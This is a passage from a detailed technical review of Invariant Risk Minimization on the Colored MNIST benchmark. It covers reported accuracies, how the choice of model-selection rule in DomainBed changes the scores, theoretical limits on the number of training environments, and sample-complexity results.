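Arjovsky and colleagues trained the same small, fully connected network with ERM and with IRMv1, ten times each. For comparison, they trained a grayscale oracle, an ERM model given the same images with the colour removed. It cannot use colour, so its test accuracy is a practical ceiling for the other methods.

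The next table gives their mean accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations across the runs. The train-test gap is a model's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. The shortfall is the oracle's test accuracy minus the model's.

| Model | Training | Test | Train-test gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 | 70.3 | 55.9 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
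| Grayscale oracle | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Perfect digit reader (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 23.0 |

ERM's training score is higher than any general rule could achieve. As the green 7s showed, colour is the better guide in training even when the digit contradicts it, so knowing the digit as well never changes the best guess. No rule can therefore average more than 85% on new images from the training environments. ERM scored 2.4 points above that on its 50,000 training images, and chance could explain only a few tenths of a point. The network must have memorised the labels of some images whose colour was wrong. It got about 1,200 more training images right than the colour rule did.

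The network's test score of 17.1% is also above the 10% the colour rule would get. It must have predicted against the colour on some test images, probably between 8% and 9% of them, because doing so is nearly always right in that environment. Some of these predictions may come from recognising the digit, and others may be a side effect of memorisation, if new images resembled the memorised exceptions.

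For the oracle, the formula for imperfect digit readers gives 0.25 + 0.5r = 0.730, so r = 0.96, which means it puts about 96% of test digits in the right group. Its errors on the other 4% account for the 2-point gap between its 73.0% accuracy and the 75% ceiling. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST make fewer errors, but this one was trained on downsampled images with a quarter of the labels wrong.

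IRM closed 49.8 of the 55.9 points between ERM and the oracle, or 89%, without colour being specified in advance as the problem. The remaining 6.1 points are too large a gap to be due to chance. They are more than seven times the standard error of IRM's mean, which is about 0.8 given ten runs and a standard deviation of 2.5.

Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that the oracle outperforms IRM "only slightly". That is fair when compared with ERM's failure, but the difference looks bigger when measured against the 75% limit, where IRM falls 8.1 points short and the oracle 2.0. An IRM model that completely ignored colour and scored 66.9% would be putting 16% of digits in the wrong group, compared with 4% for the oracle.

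The results also show that IRM did not fully ignore colour, although it uses only the digit according to the caption to the 2019 results. A model's expected accuracy on new images is a weighted average of its accuracy on images where colour agrees with the label and its accuracy on those where it disagrees, so it changes linearly with β. If memorisation played no part, the 3.9-point gap in IRM's accuracy between an average β of 0.15 and a β of 0.9 implies that it was about 5 points more accurate when colour and label agreed. The same calculation for ERM gives a difference of about 94 points, although memorisation inflates that figure.

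IRM's test accuracy is 6.1 points below the oracle's. It was already 2.7 points behind in training, and the other 3.4 points come from its larger drop in accuracy between training and test. Since 2022, researchers have proposed different causes for these two parts of the shortfall.

Invariant Risk Minimization (2019) attributes IRM's imperfect invariance to the shortage of examples at extreme outputs. This is plausible. If 1% of an environment's images, or 250, have such outputs, the proportion of them with label 1 has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points when the true figure is 75%. The difference between two environments has a standard error of almost 4 points, so a real difference of 2 or 3 points would be hard to detect.

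Limited data is a less certain explanation for the lost accuracy. Across the whole dataset, the average product of digit and label is 0.5 in both environments, and estimates from samples of 25,000 images typically differ by about 0.008. The average product of colour and label differs by 0.2, or 26 times as much. A very large λ would still push the model to cancel the small accidental difference, but in the weighted-sum model this takes a colour weight of only about 0.04, positive or negative, which is far too small to outweigh a digit weight near 0.5. Sampling error could reduce accuracy more in a network that can adjust its output for individual images, but Arjovsky and colleagues did not test this by varying the amount of data.

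### How repeatable the result is

IRM's test accuracy varied four times as much between runs as ERM's. Early outside attempts were also unstable. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, written by a programmer who didn't know the original code was already public, asked readers for hyperparameters that would make training stable. After seeing the original code, the programmer concluded that the warm-up was the important step.

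The 2019 result can be reproduced with suitable settings. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reused earlier hyperparameters where possible and reported test accuracies of 13.8% for ERM and 65.5 ± 2.3% for IRM. Its training accuracies, 86.3% for ERM and 71.1% for IRM, were also close to the 2019 figures.

According to *Fishr*, though, those settings came from a random search of 50 trials. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* calls results of this kind an optimistic view of invariant learning, because earlier researchers had used some validation data for tuning. Later experiments examined how much of IRM's lead depends on such choices.

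### What the benchmark holds fixed

In Colored MNIST, only the colour flip rate differs between environments. This makes the results easy to interpret, but real data sources usually differ in several ways at once.

The label noise is the most important thing that stays the same across environments. Suppose it were 0.25 in one training environment and 0.15 in the other, perhaps because one group of annotators was more careful. The best digit predictor would then be d = 0.5 in the first and d = 0.7 in the second, the same difference of 0.2 that marks colour as spurious. With the compromise d = 0.6, the summed penalty would be 0.0072, not far below the colour predictor's 0.0098, and IRM would treat the digit as a spurious feature too. The noise could vary freely in the three-variable regression without breaking the invariance, but with a two-class label, more noise moves the average label for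 a given digit towards one half, so the invariance disappears.

The mix of digits and the proportion of each label are also the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this lets a rival approach, conditional domain adaptation, pass the test. That approach looks for features that have the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label, as digit shapes do in Colored MNIST. If the group 5 to 9 were mostly 7s in one environment and mostly 8s in the other, the distribution of shapes would differ, but 7s and 8s would still belong to the same class and IRM's condition would still hold. The benchmark therefore does not test one of IRM's main theoretical advantages.

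Colour is also an unusually simple shortcut. It takes only two values, covers the whole digit, and has its own input channels. In the cows and camels example that motivated IRM, the backgrounds vary continuously and overlap with the animals. The causal order in Colored MNIST is also fixed. Apart from noise, the digit determines the label and the label determines the colour.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* constructed variants in which this last relation differs. In one, the label is the digit's class, without noise. Each image receives a random colour, and a selection step then keeps some combinations of digit and colour more often than others. This makes colour and label correlated, and the strength of the correlation varies between environments. However, the complete image always determines the label in the same way, so colour cannot improve a model that already classifies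 the digits perfectly. With enough data and capacity, ERM can therefore find the invariant solution by itself, which the label noise in the standard benchmark prevents.

The test environment is also extreme. The colour rule would score higher than a perfect digit reader at any colour flip rate below 0.25, so a milder shift, such as from 0.15 to 0.2, would have favoured the shortcut. At a rate of 0.9, a model that relies on colour scores very poorly. This is suitable for testing whether a model has learned to ignore colour, but it gives little idea of how often a real shift would be severe enough to justify IRM's lower training accuracy.

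Finally, the benchmark comes with two cleanly separated environments. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, objects that such a division is often impractical or untrue to the data, as when a robot collects images while the light changes gradually, and proposes a method that needs only the order in which the data arrived. Even when a division is available, it may not be the best one. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* replaced the two environments of Colored MNIST with new ones constructed from the predictions of an ERM model. With these, IRM's test accuracy was 68.4 ± 2.7%, slightly higher than with the original division.

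Majumdar's version of the benchmark keeps the 75% limit but uses training flip rates of 0.1 and 0.4. The colour rule's average training accuracy is therefore 75%, no better than the digit's, and the difference between the environments is three times as large as in the original. With squared loss, the best colour-only and digit-only predictors have the same summed risk, so any positive λ gives the digit predictor the lower IRM objective, whereas the original needs a λ of about 25. ERM still failed at test time, but the problem is considerably easier for IRM.

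In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead. They trained simple classifiers on features from CLIP, a network already trained on images and their captions, and did not train CLIP further. ERM scored 17.0% at test time, almost the same as in 2019, while IRMv1 scored 59.9%, seven points lower than in 2019. They warn that such scores can't be compared directly with the original benchmark because the features and training procedure are different.

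## Repeat experiments from 2020: how model selection changes the score

IRM's score of 66.9% on Colored MNIST depends on a penalty weight of 91,257, a warm-up of 190 steps and several other chosen settings. Model selection comprises the rule for choosing these hyperparameters and when to stop training, and the data the rule may use. Experiments since 2020 show that changing only the selection rule can shift IRM's score on this benchmark by almost 50 points.

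### The choice behind the 2019 score

Arjovsky and colleagues do not say how they selected models for the Colored MNIST experiment. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky's group trained IRMv1 networks with random hyperparameters, measured each network's accuracy in both training environments and the test environment, and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the three. They set the hyperparameters for ERM arbitrarily.

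A network that follows colour has low test accuracy, so this rule favours networks that ignore colour, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test. Kamath and colleagues consider this a significant advantage for IRMv1. In their comparison, they drew random hyperparameters for both methods and looked at the spread of results over 100 repetitions. They add that nobody knows a principled way to choose λ.

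Luck is only a small part of the problem, because the 66.9% is a mean over ten runs and the sampling error from 10,000 test images is about half a point. The larger problem is that someone with a new task has no labelled test data, so they could not find good settings this way.

Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this in their linear simulations by using one of the three training environments to choose λ. Colored MNIST has only two training environments, so setting one aside would leave IRM with a single environment to train on and no other to compare it with.

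### Why validation accuracy favours colour

Machine learning practitioners usually set aside some of the training data as a validation set and keep the model with the highest accuracy on it. On new images from the two training environments, the colour rule is 85% accurate, while reading the digit perfectly gives only 75%. Anyone who tuned λ by validation accuracy would therefore choose a value close to zero, which is effectively ERM.

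Holding out a whole environment for validation does not help. A colour rule learned at a flip rate of 0.1 scores 80% in the environment with a rate of 0.2, and one learned at 0.2 scores 90% in the environment with a rate of 0.1, so the average is again 85%.

The next table gives the figure, in per cent, by which each selection rule would rank three idealised models.

| Quantity that the rule maximises | Colour rule | Perfect digit reader | Null predictor |
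|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images from the training environments | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Accuracy in a training environment left out of training | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Accuracy on images from the test environment | 10 | 75 | 50 |
| Lowest accuracy in any environment, including the test (2019) | 10 | 75 | 50 |

Only the rules that use the test environment put the digit reader first.

### DomainBed

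*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made the selection rule part of the experiment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, built DomainBed, a software package for comparing methods that aim to work in new environments. Its first version covered nine methods and seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST. For the conference version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), which covered fourteen methods, they trained 58,000 networks.

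For each method and test environment, the 2020 study trained 20 networks, each with a random combination of hyperparameters. It used 80% of the data from every environment for training and final scoring, and kept the other 20% for model selection. The whole procedure was run three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits each time. The reported standard errors therefore include variation from the random hyperparameter search, which most earlier papers had ignored.

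They applied three selection rules to the same searches:

- Training-domain validation keeps the network with the highest accuracy on the held-out images from all training environments.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a copy without each training environment in turn, scores it on the missing one, and averages the scores. The best hyperparameters are then used to train on all the training environments.
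- Test-domain validation keeps the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test environment. It allows one look per combination of hyperparameters, at the end of training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include test-domain validation to show what a method could achieve with better model selection, but they do not consider it a valid way to benchmark a method. They limit the number of evaluations on the test domain because someone with unlimited access could train on the test data.

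Their Colored MNIST also differs from the original. They use full-size images and a small convolutional network, and they test on each of the three environments in turn. Their description of the dataset gives the second environment a flip rate of 0.3, but the label on their results corresponds to 0.2. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with standard errors, from the 2021 version.

| Selection rule | Method | Test at 0.1 | Test at 0.2 | Test at 0.9 |
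|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 71.7 ± 0.1 | 72.9 ± 0.2 | 10.0 ± 0.1 |
| Training-domain | IRM | 72.5 ± 0.1 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 10.2 ± 0.3 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 10.0 ± 0.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 46.7 ± 2.4 | 51.2 ± 0.3 | 23.1 ± 10.7 |
| Test-domain | ERM | 71.8 ± 0.4 | 72.9 ± 0.1 | 28.7 ± 0.5 |
| Test-domain | IRM | 72.0 ± 0.1 | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 58.5 ± 3.3 |

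The last column corresponds to the standard benchmark. In that column, IRM beats ERM by 0.2 points with training-domain validation, and both methods score what a rule using colour alone would. The other twelve methods do no better, and all fourteen score between 9.8% and 10.5%.

The search range helps explain this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew λ between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the squared-loss calculation for Colored MNIST, the colour predictor beats the digit predictor when λ is below about 25, and 40% of the draws fall there. (The threshold will differ somewhat for cross-entropy.) A search of 20 draws has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of containing no such value. Almost every search therefore includes a version of IRM that behaves like ERM, and selecting by validation accuracy will favour it. A very long warm-up also makes IRM behave like ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz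 note that most of the methods have settings under which they act like ERM.

Test-domain validation raises ERM's score by 19 points and IRM's by 48. In 2019 only IRM was tuned this way, so its lead of 49.8 points overstated the difference between the methods. When both are tuned this way, the lead is 30 points, or 35 in the first version of DomainBed, where IRM scored 65.2% and ERM 30.0%. The networks differ from those of 2019, so this is not an exact correction. Still, a lead of 30 points is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that the IRM penalty can raise the score beyond what tuning ERM achieves.

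DomainBed has no grayscale oracle, but ERM's score in the middle column can be used instead. The training flip rates there are 0.1 and 0.9, so colour agrees with the label on half of the pooled images and doesn't help ERM, which learns the digits and scores 72.9%. IRM's 58.5% in the last column is 14 points lower, whereas the gap in 2019 was 6.1 points. Part of the difference may come from the smaller search, which had 20 trials instead of 50. On average, only three or four of the 20 have a λ above 10,000, and each of those also needs a suitable warm-up. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that limiting looks at the test domain can make these scores pessimistic.

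### Guessing as the best strategy

The scores are about 50% under leave-one-domain-out validation, although ERM reaches 72% or 73% in the same test environments under the other two rules. This is probably because the rule selects hyperparameters that produce networks that have learned nothing. Suppose again that the training rates are 0.1 and 0.9. A copy trained at 0.1 learns that red means 1, and a copy trained at 0.9 learns the reverse, so each is right only 10% of the time in the other's environment. An untrained network is right half the time in both, so the rule selects its hyperparameters. Training on both environments together would have taught the network to read digits, but the rule selects hyperparameters without testing a network trained that way.

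IRM probably did not learn to ignore colour, even partly, despite its 23.1% in the last column. Three scores with a mean of 23.1 and a standard error of 10.7 cannot include one above 50%. The figures fit two repetitions at about 10% and one at about 49%, which is no better than guessing. In the first version of DomainBed, IRM scored 10.0 ± 0.2% under the same rule.

### The 2019 settings on other versions of the benchmark

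In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) kept the training settings from the original code and changed the data. Their experiments therefore show how IRMv1 behaves once a good λ is known, and whether that λ still works on a slightly different problem.

They also generalised the method to more than two classes. Each class gets its own colour and each network output gets its own multiplier, so the penalty is the squared length of a gradient with one entry per class. They used this form even for two classes, where it is slightly stricter than the original because it checks the scale of each output separately. It scored 66.2% on the standard benchmark, close to the 2019 result.

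One experiment varied the difference between the two training flip rates while keeping their average at 0.2. If the rates are equal, no method can use the environments to identify the spurious cue. IRMv1 beat ERM as soon as the rates differed at all, and it beat guessing once the difference reached 0.05. Its accuracy rose with the difference and eventually came close to the 70.6% of a grayscale model with the same architecture.

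This dependence is stronger than we would expect from the objective alone. With squared loss and flip rates of 0.175 and 0.225, the digit predictor has the lower IRM objective once λ exceeds about 61. The original λ is about 1,500 times larger, so the objective should clearly favour the digit predictor. Sampling error is also a poor explanation, because the average product of colour and label differs by 0.1 between these environments, more than ten times the difference expected by chance with 25,000 images in each. The weak results at small differences therefore point to a problem in training the network, although these calculations use squared loss and a very simple model.

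Choe and colleagues then let the label noise differ between the training environments, so that the digit was no longer a perfectly invariant cue. They kept the average noise at 0.25 and the flip rates at 0.1 and 0.2.

| Difference in label noise | IRMv1 test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2% |
| 0.05 | 70.4% |
| 0.1 | about 50% |
| well above 0.1 | falls towards ERM's score |

The result at 0.1 agrees with the earlier calculation, in which label noise of 0.25 and 0.15 made the digit almost as variable as colour. Choe and colleagues suggest that the network either discards both cues here or weighs them equally. They describe the pattern as a nearly smooth shift towards whichever cue varies less. This is reassuring for real data, where no relation is likely to be exactly the same everywhere, but it also means IRM can discard the right feature if that feature's reliability varies more than the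 shortcut's.

The higher accuracy at 0.05 is harder to explain, because the digit is less invariant there than in the standard benchmark. If the runs varied as much as in 2019, the 4.2-point rise is probably more than chance. Test accuracy at a single flip rate evidently depends on more than how invariant a model is.

The most useful finding for model selection is that one set of hyperparameters worked on several versions of the task without further tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention an earlier proposal to choose hyperparameters on a separate dataset whose environments are all available, and then reuse them. Choe and colleagues' results support this idea only weakly, because their variants share the original's digits, network and test flip rate, and a practitioner would rarely have a dataset so similar to the problem at hand.

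### The score under a stated rule in 2026

Recent papers still use different selection rules. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* chose the models for one of its Colored MNIST comparisons by holding out one environment at a time. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, used training-domain validation and listed IRM at 10.2%. They compared their own method against that figure, but they copied it from the 2021 DomainBed results, so it is not new evidence about IRM.

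That method, Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), first trains a network by ERM. An adversary then constructs test distributions that are consistent with the training data under certain causal assumptions, and the classifier trains against the worst of them. With DomainBed's selection rule and number of trials, CRO scored 76.0 ± 0.7% at a flip rate of 0.9.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also plotted the risk on held-out training images (the validation risk) against the risk in the test environment, for networks saved at different points during CRO training. The two risks were nearly equal when the test flip rate was 0.1 or 0.2, but at 0.9 the validation risk predicted the test risk poorly. Many networks with a validation risk between 0.35 and 0.42 had a test risk between 0.22 and 0.30, and networks with the same validation risk differed widely in test risk.

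The plotted risks appear to be error rates, since they match the accuracies in the paper's results. If so, these networks were right on 58% to 65% of the training environments' images and on 70% to 78% of the test images. A network that ignored colour would be equally accurate on both. The midpoints of these ranges imply that the networks were about 17 points more accurate when colour and label disagreed than when they agreed, so they had learned to predict against the colour. The 76.0% is also above the 72% or 73% that DomainBed's networks reach by reading digits. CRO seems to have reversed the shortcut instead of ignoring it, which helps only because the test environment reverses it too.

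The result still shows that selection depends on which models the search produces. A model that scores 76% at a flip rate of 0.9 can score at most 71% on new images from the training environments, even if it recognises every digit correctly. A model that predicts from colour would score about 85% on those images, so validation would select it instead. CRO can therefore only have scored well under this rule because its search produced no such model. DomainBed's range for λ almost guarantees that an IRM search will produce one.

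### An incomplete method or an impossible test

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They argue that choosing hyperparameters is part of learning and requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Training-domain validation assumes that the two are similar. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that all environments, including the test environment, come from a common population. IRM assumes invariance. Its inventors should therefore specify how to choose λ in a way that fits this assumption, which they did not do for Colored MNIST in 2019.

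The results support this criticism of the 2019 comparison. IRM's lead was 49.8 points when only IRM was tuned on the test environment, about 30 when both methods were, and 0.2 when neither was. A practitioner who tuned IRM without the test environment, as is normal, would have gained almost nothing on this task.

A defender of IRM can reply that the benchmark makes it impossible to select a good model without test data, because nothing in the training environments shows that the link between colour and label will reverse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST's environments change the relation between image and label, whereas those in DomainBed's other six datasets change only the appearance of the images. The failure of all fourteen methods under training-domain validation fits this view, since a test that every method fails cannot show which methods are better. *What Is Missing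 in IRM Training and Evaluation?* later replaced the single test environment with test environments at 19 flip rates, which makes the result depend less on one extreme case.

But this defence only shows that no rule based on accuracy in these two environments can favour the digit. Other rules might still work without access to the test data, because validation images can also be used to measure invariance. In the squared-loss example, the colour predictor's derivative inside the penalty is 0.07 away from zero in each training environment. If DomainBed's three environments are equally large, each has about 4,700 validation images, and the standard error of the derivative is between 0.006 and 0.008. The colour predictor's violation is roughly ten times the standard error, so it would be easy to detect.

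A suitable rule might discard every model whose penalty on validation images is clearly above zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest. It would discard the colour predictor, keep the null and digit predictors, and choose the digit predictor because its accuracy is 75% rather than 50%. The rule uses no test data and rests on the same assumption as IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a related proposal, selecting by the training objective including its penalty, but all three rules they tested use accuracy alone.

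Such a rule would still need a threshold for "clearly above zero", and a network that used colour only slightly might have a penalty below it. The rule would also accept any predictor that relies on colour but satisfies the penalty, so it could be no more reliable than the penalty itself.

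## Theory from 2020: how many environments IRM needs

A feature can have the same relation to the label in every training environment but a different one in a new environment. IRM's constraint would not exclude such a feature even if a solver enforced it perfectly. Whether IRM works therefore depends on the number of training environments and how much they differ.

### The 2019 guarantee for linear models

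Arjovsky and colleagues proved one guarantee, for linear models with unlimited data. They assume the label is a weighted sum of hidden causal variables Z₁ plus noise ε, which is independent of Z₁ and has mean zero. Other hidden variables, Z₂, may depend on the noise in any way, which makes them spurious. The model's only input is X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂. Some linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from X.

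The representation is a matrix Φ, and its rank r is the number of independent features it keeps from the d inputs. The guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r training environments in "linear general position", a condition that prevents them from being too similar.

To see what this condition does, let x be the difference between the learned coefficients and the true ones. If the classifier is optimal in environment e, the vector

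qᵉ = E[XᵉᵀXᵉ]x − E[Xᵉᵀεᵉ]

must lie among the directions that Φ discards, which form a space of d − r dimensions. General position means that, for any nonzero x, the vectors qᵉ from the training environments span more than d − r dimensions. They cannot all fit into the discarded space, so x must be zero and the learned rule is the true one. A new environment usually adds a new direction and so removes one degree of freedom.

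Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, with enough environments, the condition fails only when the environments are finely tuned. But with 392 inputs, as in Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps one feature needs more than 783 environments, and one that keeps 100 features needs at least 296. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. In the three-variable regression, for example, the theorem requires more than three environments, although two identify the right rule.

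Arjovsky et al. tried to extend IRM's guarantee from linear to nonlinear models. They needed a nonlinear version of general position, under which each environment again removes a degree of freedom, but they could not formulate one and prove that it almost always holds.

### A threshold at the number of spurious features

The 2019 theorem does not connect the rank of Φ to the solution that IRM's objective selects, and it leaves open what happens with fewer environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, settled both points for a particular model of the data:

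- The label y is +1 or −1, with fixed probabilities.
- The invariant features are Gaussian, with mean y·μ_c and the same variance in every environment.
- The spurious features (Rosenfeld and colleagues call them environmental) are Gaussian with mean y·μₑ, and both μₑ and their variance depend on the environment.
- The input is a function of all these features that loses no information.

The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective. Suppose the input is a linear function of the features, and s of those features are spurious. With more than s environments, barring degenerate cases, every useful linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features. With s or fewer environments, if the spurious features' mean vectors are linearly independent across environments, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses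 spurious features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM's optimal solution is not the invariant predictor.

The proof combines spurious features so that their variation across environments cancels. For a Gaussian feature with mean ±m and variance v, the best coefficient for predicting the label is 2m/v. Suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their values of m are 2 and 1 in the first environment, 1 and 2 in the second, and 2 and −1 in a third. Their sum has variance 2, and its m is 3 in the first two environments and 1 in the third. The best coefficient for the sum is therefore 3 in the first two environments but 1 in the third.

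| Feature | Best coefficient, environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spurious feature | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Second spurious feature | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Their sum | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each feature fails the invariance test by itself, but their sum passes it in the first two environments. The sum also predicts the label correctly 98% of the time there, so IRM's objective favours keeping it. If both correlations reversed at test time, the sum would be right only 2% of the time. The sum fails the test when the third environment is added, and no other mixture of the two features passes in all three.

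In general, the task is to find a direction p for which p·μₑ is the same multiple of the variance in every environment. Each environment contributes one linear equation, and p has s unknown entries, so a solution exists when there are at most s environments and generally doesn't when there are more.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the spurious features are informative enough, a predictor that uses only those features satisfies the constraint and makes fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. This can be much worse than mixing in a trace of the spurious features, which would do little harm. In their simulations, such a predictor remained possible until the number of environments was roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones.

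They also tested the threshold on synthetic data with three invariant and six spurious features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones until the spurious correlations were reversed. With up to six environments, IRM usually behaved like ERM and failed after the reversal. With seven or more, it came close to the best invariant predictor. The 2019 formula would have required more than nine. In a few runs IRM found the invariant solution with exactly six environments, perhaps because the competing solution is then a single point that an optimiser can easily miss. Training was unstable throughout, and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned.

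### The nonlinear construction

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. Their theorem concerns the penalised objective, not the exact constraint. The construction works as follows:

1. In high dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean. A ball slightly larger than that distance therefore contains almost all of an environment's spurious features.
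2. Draw such a ball around the mean μₑ of each training environment, and another around its mirror image −μₑ, because the sign depends on the label.
3. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the invariant features. Outside them, let it output everything, and give the spurious features the coefficients that ERM would choose.
4. The penalty then comes only from the fraction p of training inputs outside the balls. The gradient is at most proportional to p, so the penalty shrinks like p².
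5. If a new environment's mean is far from all the balls, almost all of its inputs fall outside them, and the predictor gives ERM's answers.

Suppose there are 100 spurious features with variance 1, and the balls have a radius of about 14. The theorem's formula gives p ≤ e^(−12.5), or about four in a million, so most training sets of 50,000 examples would contain no input outside the balls. But in a new environment whose mean is 20 units from every ball's centre, nearly every input would lie outside them. If the spurious correlations in that environment also reverse strongly enough, the error rate is at least about 97.5%.

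The predictor may even score better than the truly invariant one on IRM's objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM's predictions have a lower risk on the few training inputs outside the balls. This gain shrinks in proportion to p, more slowly than the penalty, so for any fixed λ the predictor should achieve a lower objective value than the invariant one once there are enough spurious features.

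Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the nonlinear case, which goes further than their proof. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. A similar construction would work against any objective computed only from training data, because a flexible enough model can do anything where there are no data. They do extend the result to several of IRM's successors. A real network's behaviour in regions without data depends on its architecture and training, which the theorem does not consider. The construction does rule out any guarantee based only on a low value of IRM's objective.

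### Two environments and one colour

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, so it meets the linear threshold. The best coefficient for colour, coded as ±1, is the logarithm of the odds that colour and label agree. It is ln 9 = 2.20 at a flip rate of 0.1 and ln 4 = 1.39 at 0.2. Colored MNIST has no second spurious feature that could cancel this difference.

The Gaussian model does not fit the dataset exactly, because colour is binary and the pixels are not a linear function of digit class and colour. But the idealised problem is small enough to check directly. A representation that depends only on the digit's group (0 to 4 or 5 to 9) and the colour can distinguish four kinds of image, and there are 15 ways to sort these into classes. Any sorting that leaves one kind by itself fails IRM's constraint, because the share with the label 1 differs between the environments,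 as it did for the green 7s. Only three sortings pass:

- putting all images together;
- separating images whose digit and colour suggest the same label from the rest;
- separating the images by digit group.

The first two are useless for prediction because every class in them has the label 1 exactly half the time. The digit is therefore the solution to the full IRM problem, and a shortage of environments cannot explain the shortfall in this idealised version. The practical method solves a different problem, with a weaker penalty, finite data and a neural network. Kamath and colleagues later found variants of the dataset in which the penalty allows the use of colour no matter how many environments there are.

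The nonlinear theorem has little bearing on this benchmark. With one spurious feature, the same formula guarantees only that at most 88% of training inputs fall outside the balls, so the predictor would not look invariant during training. Every combination of digit and colour in the test environment also occurs in training, only at a different frequency, so there is no unseen region where a predictor could behave differently. A flip rate of 0.9 is also the mirror image of 0.1, and the construction places balls around the mirror images too. The theorem is more worrying for photographs, where backgrounds can vary in hundreds of ways and a new environment may be unlike anything in the training data.

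### How much data IRM needs

These results assume unlimited data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how many examples IRM and ERM need, and finds that the answer depends on how the spurious correlation arises.

In the first case, called covariate shift, the complete input predicts the label in the same way everywhere and only the mix of inputs changes. Both methods then converge to the same correct solution. Suppose that the learner chooses among H candidate models, that no example has a loss above L, and that the result may fail with probability δ. To get within ν of the lowest possible risk, it is enough for ERM to have

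(8L²/ν²)·ln(2H/δ)

examples. For IRM, the sufficient number is the larger of

(8L²/ν²)·ln(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²)·ln(2/δ),

where L′ limits the derivative inside the penalty and ε is the amount of penalty that the method tolerates. The first expression is barely larger than ERM's, and the second does not grow with H. For a large class of models, the two methods therefore need about the same amount of data.

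In the second case, which includes Colored MNIST, a spurious feature is either caused by the label or shares a hidden cause with it. ERM keeps using the spurious feature however much data it has. Given enough environments, IRM gets within √ε of the right coefficients with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². The number of environments that is sufficient grows like n for linear models of n inputs and like nᵖ for polynomials of degree p. For a quadratic model of 392 inputs, that is on the order of 150,000 environments. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the proof of the linear result, but correcting it left the main findings unchanged.

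The experiments used two environments throughout and varied the number of training images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. In the covariate-shift version, a selection step links colour to a noise-free label.

| Training images | ERM, standard | IRM, standard | ERM, covariate shift | IRM, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| 5,000 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 76.1 | 71.2 |
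| 10,000 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| 30,000 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| 60,000 | 28.0 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 |

Under covariate shift, neither method is consistently better, as the theory predicts. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* suggests that many of DomainBed's human-labelled datasets have covariate shift, which may be why IRM had no advantage on them. Another possible reason is that the features of different environments, such as photographs and sketches of birds, have no values in common for IRM to compare.

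On the standard version, IRM needed more than 5,000 images to beat ERM, and its accuracy was still rising steeply at 60,000. The reason is probably the number of candidate models, since a network with some 300,000 weights can fit a few thousand images in many ways. Difficulty in detecting the variation in colour does not explain it, because with 2,500 images per environment, the difference between environments in the average product of colour and label is about ten times its standard error.

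In a third version, colour indicates whether the label was flipped, rather than the label itself. With 60,000 images, IRM reached 55.1% accuracy, little better than guessing, compared with 32.4% for ERM.

The experiment that produced the 67.2% selected models by training-domain validation, under which IRM scored 10.2% in DomainBed. But the experiment's four candidate values of λ were all too large for IRM to behave like ERM, so most of the selection had already happened when those values were chosen using knowledge of the 2019 settings.

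### When the full IRM problem has the right solution

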